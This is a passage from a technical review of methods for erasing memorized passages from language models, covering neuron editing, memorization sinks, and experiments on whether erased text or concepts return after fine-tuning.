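### The advantage over REVS did not carry over

On three other models, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than Output Vector Editing did, even with twenty updates.

| Model | Five updates | Twenty updates | REVS |
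|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-1B | 90.24% | 84.39% | 36.10% |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.67% | 65.33% | 14.00% |
| Llama2-7B | 57.67% | 18.00% | 14.00% |

Hakimi and colleagues tuned their method on 240 of the 634 OLMo-7B passages and used the same settings everywhere, which probably accounts for part of the difference. In the two smaller models, the method also often found too few suitable neurons to use all twenty updates.

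REVS succeeded on Llama2-7B, but erasing a single passage multiplied perplexity by about 2.4 on average, while Output Vector Editing left it almost unchanged. Some of the ranks in the REVS settings exceeded the size of Llama 2's smaller vocabulary, but perplexity still rose by about 75% with adjusted settings. Which method does less damage therefore depends on the model, and a developer would need to test both on its own model.

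Rewriting didn't always work better than zeroing. When the researchers edited only one position, rewriting left fewer passages recoverable than zeroing did on Llama2-7B and SmolLM-360M, but slightly more on OLMo-1B.

### Reserving neurons for memorization

All these edits come after ordinary training has determined which neurons store memorized data. Researchers have also tried to control this during training, beginning with image classifiers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. Their method, example-tied dropout, kept some neurons active for every image and activated others only when the network trained on the particular images assigned to them.

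After training, the network reproduced the wrong labels for 100% of the mislabelled handwritten digits and 99% of the mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When the researchers switched off the reserved neurons, those figures fell to 0.1% and 3%. The network lost little accuracy on the correctly labelled images, and the ones it got wrong were unusual or ambiguous.

Memorized wrong labels are easier to separate from a model's general abilities than memorized prose is. Maini and colleagues found that the weight changes that helped with mislabelled images were nearly opposite to those that helped with correctly labelled ones. A repeated story doesn't create this conflict, because a model learns ordinary English from it along with the story's wording.

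### Why directing the updates was not enough

Ghosal and colleagues first tried a stricter separation in a language model, using the same repeated children's stories as in their removal experiments. They divided the neurons in every MLP block into a general group and a memorization group. Repeated stories could change only the memorization group's weights, and all other stories could change only the general group's weights. This method is called gradient masking because it blocks part of the gradient that would normally update the weights.

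This approach failed in two ways. First, the model predicted new stories considerably worse than a normally trained one, even with all its neurons switched on. Its general neurons had learned nothing directly from the repeated stories, although these contained useful English. Second, switching off the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse, and this extra damage grew as training went on.

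The extra damage occurs because the general neurons learned to work alongside the memorization neurons, an effect Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation. The memorization neurons were never updated on ordinary stories, but they were active while the model processed those stories.

Removing memorization neurons can damage a model's output on ordinary text when the general neurons were trained alongside them. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary text is 10 and the memorization neurons happen to contribute 3. Training then adjusts the general neurons to supply the remaining 7. When the developer removes the memorization neurons, the output drops to 7, whereas a model that had never contained them would have learned to produce the full 10 with its general neurons.

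In the simplified linear network that Ghosal and colleagues analysed, the update to the general weights *W_g* on an ordinary example is

$$\Delta W_g = \gamma\,(\mathbf{y} - W_g\mathbf{x}_g - W_m\mathbf{x}_m)\,\mathbf{x}_g^{\mathsf T}$$

Here **y** is the correct output, γ is the learning rate, and **x**_g and **x**_m are the activations of the general and memorization neurons. Blocking the gradient keeps the memorization weights *W_m* from changing on this example, but they still affect the error that *W_g* learns to correct.

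Ghosal and colleagues prove that, after *N* such updates, the network with its memorization neurons removed differs from one that was never trained on the memorized example by at least an amount proportional to γ*N*(1 − γ)^*N*. This minimum grows at first but starts to shrink after about 1/γ updates, or 1,000 if the learning rate is 0.001. The proof explains why removal does damage, but it doesn't show that the damage must keep growing, as it did in the experiment.

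*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to reduce this damage during training, though it was developed for removing capabilities rather than passages. Whenever the model trains on data it should retain, the method sets the removable weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.

### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues propose training the general neurons on every text while giving each text some extra neurons, which they call memorization sinks, where its exact wording can accumulate.

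The method divides each MLP block into shared neurons, which are active on all text, and a pool of sinks. Each training sequence has an ID that determines which sinks are active when the model trains on it, so a repeated text activates the same sinks each time. In the small story model, 70% of the 4,096 neurons in each block were shared. The other 30%, about 1,230 neurons, were sinks, and each story activated about 370 of them. Training updates the shared neurons and the active sinks together. After training, the developer permanently switches off all the sinks.

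The shared neurons can memorize a passage, but they tend to forget it because the model trains on many other texts before the passage appears again, and those updates partly overwrite it. In ordinary training, the model then relearns the passage, and this cycle spreads the memory across the network. A sink is inactive for most other texts, so it retains more of what it learned. When the passage returns, its sinks already help the model predict it well, which leaves less error for the shared neurons to correct.

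The same arrangement reduces co-adaptation. Each sink is missing about 70% of the time, so the shared neurons can't come to depend on it the way the general neurons depended on the memorization group under gradient masking.

In the story model, switching off the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss in a model that had never memorized them. The model predicted new stories about as well as one trained normally on the same data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. This is a much better trade-off than Ghosal and colleagues got by removing neurons from a normally trained model, but the remaining gap in loss on the repeated stories means the shared neurons had kept some of the memorized text.

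The larger tests used two models, one with 360 million parameters trained on 1 billion tokens and one with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a broad mix of web pages, books and other sources, with 5,000 children's stories repeated during training. Under normal training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap in both models. The models also kept the benefit of repetition, predicting new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once.

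Closing half the gap in loss between memorized and new stories could stop most exact recitation. If new stories have a loss of 1.5 and a memorized one has a loss of about 0.0075, closing half the gap raises the memorized story's loss to roughly 0.75. At that average loss per token, the chance of sampling a particular 48-token continuation without an error is about e^−36, which is practically zero. But some passages may have a much lower loss than average, and Ghosal and colleagues report losses rather than how many passages the models could still recite.

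### What sinks cost

The approach can't help with an existing model. The final model also lacks part of the network used during training, which matters more in small models, whose predictions on new text suffered more. Both of the larger models were trained on only one to three tokens of text per parameter, far fewer than commercial models, so the drawbacks at that scale are uncertain.

Sinks also depend on recognizing repeated text. In the larger tests, each document's ID was a hash, a number calculated from its exact tokens. A second copy with a different headline or spacing would normally get a different hash and activate different sinks. The method still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had inconsistent IDs, but it worked much less well at 50%. Chang and colleagues found many near-duplicates even in training data that had already been deduplicated, so an exact hash may not be reliable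 enough for ordinary web text. A developer who could identify the copies reliably might delete them instead, unless the model benefits from seeing that text more than once.

Switching off all the sinks also removes memorized text indiscriminately. A company may want its model to forget a news article but still quote a software licence correctly, and both may be stored largely in sinks. Switching off only the article's sinks wouldn't solve this, because each sink is active for about 30% of all texts with the settings used for the story model. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test selective removal, or whether someone trying to extract a passage could recover it from what the shared neurons had retained.

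## Can the erased text return after a little fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a model after pruning it, because this repairs much of the damage to its general performance. People who download an open model also fine-tune it for their own purposes. If either kind of fine-tuning brings back an erased passage, the developer has accepted the collateral damage without permanently removing the text.

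No one seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that ablated the neurons behind memorized passages and then fine-tuned the model to see whether the passages returned. The closest evidence comes from edits to a very small model, pruning the neurons for a concept, and unlearning by fine-tuning.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose someone trains an ablated model on the target passage and it soon recites the passage again. The ablation may have left most of the memory in place, or the model may simply have learned the passage a second time. To tell these apart, the researcher also has to train the ablated model on a passage of the same kind that it has never seen, and compare the number of training steps:

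$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{target}}}{N_{\text{unseen}}}$$

If the model relearns the target in 20 steps but needs 100 to learn the unseen passage, the savings are 80%, which suggests that much of the memory survived. If both take 20 steps, the target's quick return is no evidence of leftover memory. The two passages must be similar in length and predictability, since models learn ordinary prose more easily than shuffled text.

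A better control, though it takes more compute, is a second model trained on the same data without the target passage. The researcher ablates the same neurons in this model, because ablation itself may change how fast a model learns, and then trains both models on that passage.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, criticize relearning time because it usually lacks a reliable baseline. Some methods also deliberately make fine-tuning slower, so a model can resist relearning while still containing the information. Their own definition of removal is much stricter. Suppose a model learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after a perfect removal should not be predictably different. Formally, the mutual information between the edited weights *U*(θ) and the answer *Y*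 must be zero:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, but fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain the target comes closer to testing it than measuring relearning time does. If the target returns anyway, it can't have come from the fine-tuning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the matching control, a model retrained from scratch without the erased data. Fine-tuning that model on the same harmless text should not make it produce the target.

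The training text can be unrelated to the target, or it can be other passages that the same procedure erased. Other erased passages make the test more sensitive, because relearning them may undo whatever blocks recitation in general. But they must not share much text with the target. For example, training on one version of a software licence would teach the model most of another version.

### The controls at work in a toy network

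Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, ran this kind of comparison in two-layer networks small enough to read what the weights encode. Each network learned to recognize several clauses, which are groups of on/off inputs that count as present when every input in the group is on. The researchers made the network stop recognizing one clause while it still recognized the others, then fine-tuned it on different data. The table gives the median number of epochs (passes through the data) before the network again recognized the erased clause in 80% of cases.

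| Erasure method | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained only on the other clauses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (no return in 54% of runs) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (no return in 17% of runs) |
| Distillation | 17 | no return | no return |

Gradient ascent trains the network to get the clause wrong. The task-vector method fine-tunes the network to strengthen the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Both methods left the weights that encode the clause almost unchanged, and the clause often came back even when it wasn't in the training data. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on the other clauses only. The new network's weights did not resemble the original encoding, and the clause returned within 60 epochs only when the researchers trained on that clause alone.

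The distilled network serves as a rough control for unseen text. If learning the clause afresh takes 17 epochs, relearning it took about 59% fewer epochs after gradient ascent and 41% fewer after the task-vector method. These percentages may be too high, because the distilled network seems to have been unusually slow to learn, failing to learn the clause even from data that included it.

Kodama and colleagues also checked whether the clause returned because random changes to the weights disturbed a fragile edit. They found that 91% or more of the average movement lay along the line on which the erasure had moved the weights. A random movement in four dimensions, the typical clause size in their setup, would average about 42%. Fine-tuning on the other clauses therefore seems to have systematically reversed the erasure, probably because clauses that share neurons also share some of the damage,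 so repairing one helps repair another.

After gradient ascent, the clause always returned in the runs that trained on it, but in fewer than half of the runs that trained only on the other clauses. The same network can therefore give very different results depending on the training data. However, none of the three methods is an ablation, and a two-layer network for logic puzzles is very different from a language model.

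### A planted secret that returned within three steps

The closest test on memorized text is in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, May 2026). They planted a secret sentence in text split into single characters, and trained a four-layer transformer with about 810,000 parameters on it until the model completed the secret with near certainty. They then edited the model in four different places to suppress the secret, trained each edited model on the secret, and counted the steps until the secret's probability exceeded 90%.

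| Edited part | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---:|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrices in attention | 1 |
| MLP (feed-forward) block | 3 |
| Value matrices and MLP block | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

The value matrices determine what information an attention head passes on. Editing them reduced the probability of the secret to a few in a million, but one training step restored it.

Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. They may be right, but they didn't compare it with a secret the model had never seen. A network this small, trained with large enough updates, might learn any short sentence in one to three steps. The result for the unedited model doesn't settle the question either, because it is unclear why that model needed two steps to reach 90% when it already recited the secret before the test began.

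Another of their results seems to make relearning speed even weaker evidence that the secret stayed in the model. They fitted probes, simple classifiers that try to detect memorized text from a model's internal state. When they set the embeddings of the secret's tokens to zero, the probe did no better than chance. If the relearning test used the same edit, the secret came back in two steps even though the probe could no longer detect it. In that case, either the probe missed something or the model relearned the secret very quickly from scratch.

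They also fine-tuned the model on ordinary background text that didn't include the secret. Over 50 steps, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.3% in the edited model and below 1.6% in a randomly initialized model that had never been trained on it, while the unedited model kept producing it. This test has a better control, and there was no sign in it that incidental training brings the secret back. But 50 steps is a short test. In the toy networks, the erased clause took a median of 37 epochs to return after gradient ascent when the training data left it out.

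All of these were edits to weights in a controlled testbed, not ablations of located neurons, and it is uncertain how well the numbers apply to a passage that a large model memorized from the web. In Pythia-70M, a probe trained to recognize naturally memorized passages scored no better than chance on a secret that Rupa and Andy had planted by fine-tuning. Planted and natural text evidently leave different traces, so the two may return at different rates.

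### Retraining after pruning the neurons for a concept

An older experiment did remove neurons, but they were neurons for a concept. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned three small models to label the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. Then they retrained the models on the same labelling task. (Judging by how they number them, these neurons are coordinates of each layer's output, not units inside the MLP blocks.)

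The table gives F1 scores for all kinds of names. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of names the model finds, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Neurons removed | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT | Place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
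| DistilGPT2 | Random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely. In one run, its score on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then returned to 0.941 within two epochs. But two epochs on this dataset are about 3,750 training steps, with more than 7,000 labelled place names in each epoch, and the original fine-tuning took only three epochs. The model could easily have relearned the task, so its recovery is weak evidence about whether any knowledge of place names had survived.

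The result for DistilGPT2 is harder to interpret. Removing random neurons harmed the model much more than removing the supposed place-name neurons, so those neurons can't have been especially important for the task. After retraining, the model also scored higher than it had before pruning, which means the retraining added knowledge the original model lacked.

Lo and colleagues then checked which layers represented the concept after retraining. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most strongly associated with place names fell from about 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread more evenly over the layers. Some of this shift is probably automatic, because pruning removed the highest-ranked neurons, many in the last layers, and the method ranks the remaining neurons relative to one another.

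Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One originally responded to words such as "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after two epochs it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". The researchers suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, but caution that the relationship is loose.

A model can relearn an erased concept more easily than an erased passage. Place names, for example, form a large category with regular patterns of use, so a model that sees a few thousand of them can recognize others. A passage is one particular sequence of words. A model can relearn its grammar and common phrases from any text, but not the house number in an address or an unexpected word in a poem. If a concept returns, the model may therefore have learned it again, but if a passage returned during training on unrelated text, that would be strong evidence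 that the model had kept it.

Developers who retrain a pruned model to repair collateral damage risk restoring what they removed. In this experiment, retraining restored both DistilBERT's general ability to label names and the part that the pruning was meant to remove. Fine-tuning on text that excludes the erased passages would be safer, but developers would still need to test the model afterwards.

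### What happens after unlearning by fine-tuning

Researchers have studied relearning much more thoroughly for methods that erase text or facts by further training than for ablation. These methods change many weights slightly and usually leave the network intact, so their results are useful for comparison but can't be used to estimate how easily text returns after ablation.

Deeb and Roger tested whether training on some erased facts brings back others. They collected facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the years of unconnected events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Because the retraining data contained no answers to the test questions, they could train for much longer than a relearning test normally allows.

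Each method's recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's, both measured after the same training. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. This means the methods had hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

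The recovery rate includes answers that the model could have guessed. If the original model scores 80% on questions with four options, a model with no knowledge left would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which recovers about 83% of the original model's accuracy above chance. This correction is too small to change the conclusion.

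Their results also suggest that facts taught to a model by fine-tuning are harder to recover than facts from pretraining. Tests with planted text may therefore make an erasure look more permanent than it would be for naturally memorized text.

Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, directly measured recitation of verbatim text. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the Harry Potter books, erased the text with several methods, and then trained briefly on samples of the erased text. The table shows the results with 100 samples, a quarter of the largest set they used. Recitation scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the model's continuations match the original wording. Retained knowledge scores measure how well it answers questions about material it was supposed to keep.

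| Method | Recitation before | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Retained knowledge before | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RMU | 0.4 | 91.9 | 97.0 | 14.9 | 66.4 | 65.9 |
| RMU-LAT | 1.0 | 93.9 | 98.4 | 46.4 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| NPO with retained text | 0.0 | 3.0 | 17.5 | 30.3 | 6.0 | 59.6 |
| SAM+NPO | 0.0 | 2.9 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 18.4 | 61.7 |
| PRISM | 0.0 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 61.8 |

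RMU disturbs the model's internal state whenever the model processes the text to be erased, and RMU-LAT is a variant trained to withstand attacks. Both had almost stopped the model from reciting the text, but 50 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of the recitation. If the scored text included passages outside the quarter used for fine-tuning, the model must still have contained them, since it couldn't have learned them from 50 steps on that quarter.

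NPO trains the model to make the original wording less likely. SAM+NPO and Yan and colleagues' own method, PRISM, also look for weights at which small changes don't undo the erasure. Recitation returned much more slowly after these three methods. Scores between 13 and 18 are hard to interpret, because some words in a continuation will match the original by chance and the table includes no model that wasn't trained on the books.

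Resistance to relearning has to be measured together with collateral damage. In a similar test on the same books, a model erased by plain gradient ascent recited little after 100 steps of relearning (13.3), but it also scored only 2.6 on retained knowledge, so it was too damaged to recite much of anything. With NPO, training on the erased text also repaired much of the other damage. Retained knowledge fell to 6.0 after 50 steps, then rose to 59.6 after 100, about twice its level before relearning.

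In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on equal amounts of erased text, related text that the models were supposed to keep, or unrelated text. The erased text restored performance fastest. The other two also restored it, but more slowly, even though neither could have taught the models the erased text directly.

One experiment tested ways to make the model Yi-6B unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. With gradient ascent, the model's accuracy on these texts fell from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate. Fine-tuning for a single pass through the erased texts brought accuracy back to about 77% with several of the methods. These accuracy scores don't show how many texts the model could recite in full.

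When Xu and colleagues applied many successive unlearning requests, some models no longer recovered the erased text. Most of these models had also permanently lost performance on other text. They describe lasting erasure without general damage as exceptionally difficult and report one case that seemed to achieve it. With these methods, permanent erasure often comes with more collateral damage than temporary erasure.

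### Why ablation might be harder to reverse

Unlearning by training can leave the original memory in place and add something that blocks it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to suppress the target knowledge during unlearning. Later fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back just by weakening these neurons. Zero ablation adds no such suppressor. It removes output vectors along with whatever they contributed, and no small adjustment elsewhere can reactivate that contribution.

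Hakimi and colleagues rewrite a neuron's output vector so that it opposes a token, which is closer to suppression than to removal. Fine-tuning could weaken the rewritten vector and let the other neurons that promote the token outweigh it again, but Hakimi and colleagues didn't test further training.

How permanent an ablation is also depends on whether fine-tuning can change the zeros. If the researcher keeps the neuron's activation at zero throughout, the neuron can't contribute again, and the model has to use other parts to reproduce the erased passage. If the zeros are weights that training can change, the neuron may become useful again.

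A short calculation shows when this happens. Let a neuron's activation be *a_i* = φ(**w**_i · **h**), where **w**_i holds its input weights and φ is a function with φ(0) = 0. Let **g** be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of the MLP block. The gradients for the neuron's two sets of weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{v}_i} = a_i\,\mathbf{g}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i} = \phi'(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{h}$$

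If pruning has zeroed only the output vector **v**_i, the neuron still activates, so the first gradient is not zero. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the output vector from zero to −η*a_i***g**, so on the same input the neuron contributes −η*a_i*²**g**. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is −0.16**g** for an activation of 4.0 but only −0.0001**g** for an activation of 0.1. Training on the target would therefore rebuild the output vectors of the neurons that respond to it most strongly, which are often the ones the localization method chose.

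If pruning has zeroed a neuron's input weights as well as its output weights, and the neuron has no bias term, the gradients for both sets of weights are zero. Ordinary gradient descent then leaves the weights at zero, even if they aren't frozen. Two developers could report the same ablation, with identical outputs before fine-tuning, and get different results afterwards. Lo and colleagues zeroed the weights of their concept neurons and describe the concept as moving to the remaining neurons, but they don't make clear whether the zeroed weights were held at zero during fine-tuning.

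Deleting the neurons from the weight matrices is the safest way to keep fine-tuning from restoring them, because it leaves none of their weights to train. A developer who instead publishes a model with those weights set to zero can't rely on users to keep them at zero. Even LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights, can make the zeroed weights nonzero, because it adds its update to the stored weights.

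### Why the passage might return anyway

A refilled neuron learns its new output vector from the fine-tuning data. If those data don't contain the passage, nothing in the training particularly pushes the neuron back toward its old contribution. Whether the passage returns after training on unrelated text would therefore depend mainly on what the ablation missed.

Ablation probably misses much of what stores the memorized text, since even Chang and colleagues' most effective ablation may have left part of the target in redundant neurons. Fine-tuning could strengthen those neurons enough to replace the ablated ones. Because a recitation breaks off at the first wrong token, correcting a few predictions might also restore a long stretch of text.

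Some passages return without any training when the prompt changes. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* pruned 0.1% of the neurons in GPT-Neo 125M and tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. Given the opening lines of Shakespeare's first sonnet, the pruned model invented a new line and then repeated a saying about books and travel. When the prompt continued several lines further into the poem, the model completed the rest word for word. Pruning had blocked the recitation at one point without removing the later lines. It also did considerable damage elsewhere, lowering accuracy by about 9 points on other passages, compared with about 25 points on the targets. The two methods that used fine-tuning did worse, with the share of passages the model could recite in full rising from 22% to 56% under altered prompts.

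Ablation may be especially easy to undo when it targets a mechanism that many passages share, such as the attention head that Eichin and colleagues found, because the wording of each passage presumably also depends on other parts of the model. If fine-tuning on a few memorized passages restored that head's function, many others could return too. Deeb and Roger's design could be applied to text to test this. The experiment would ablate the head, retrain the model on half of the erased passages, and measure recitation of the other half, with a twin model that never saw them as the control.
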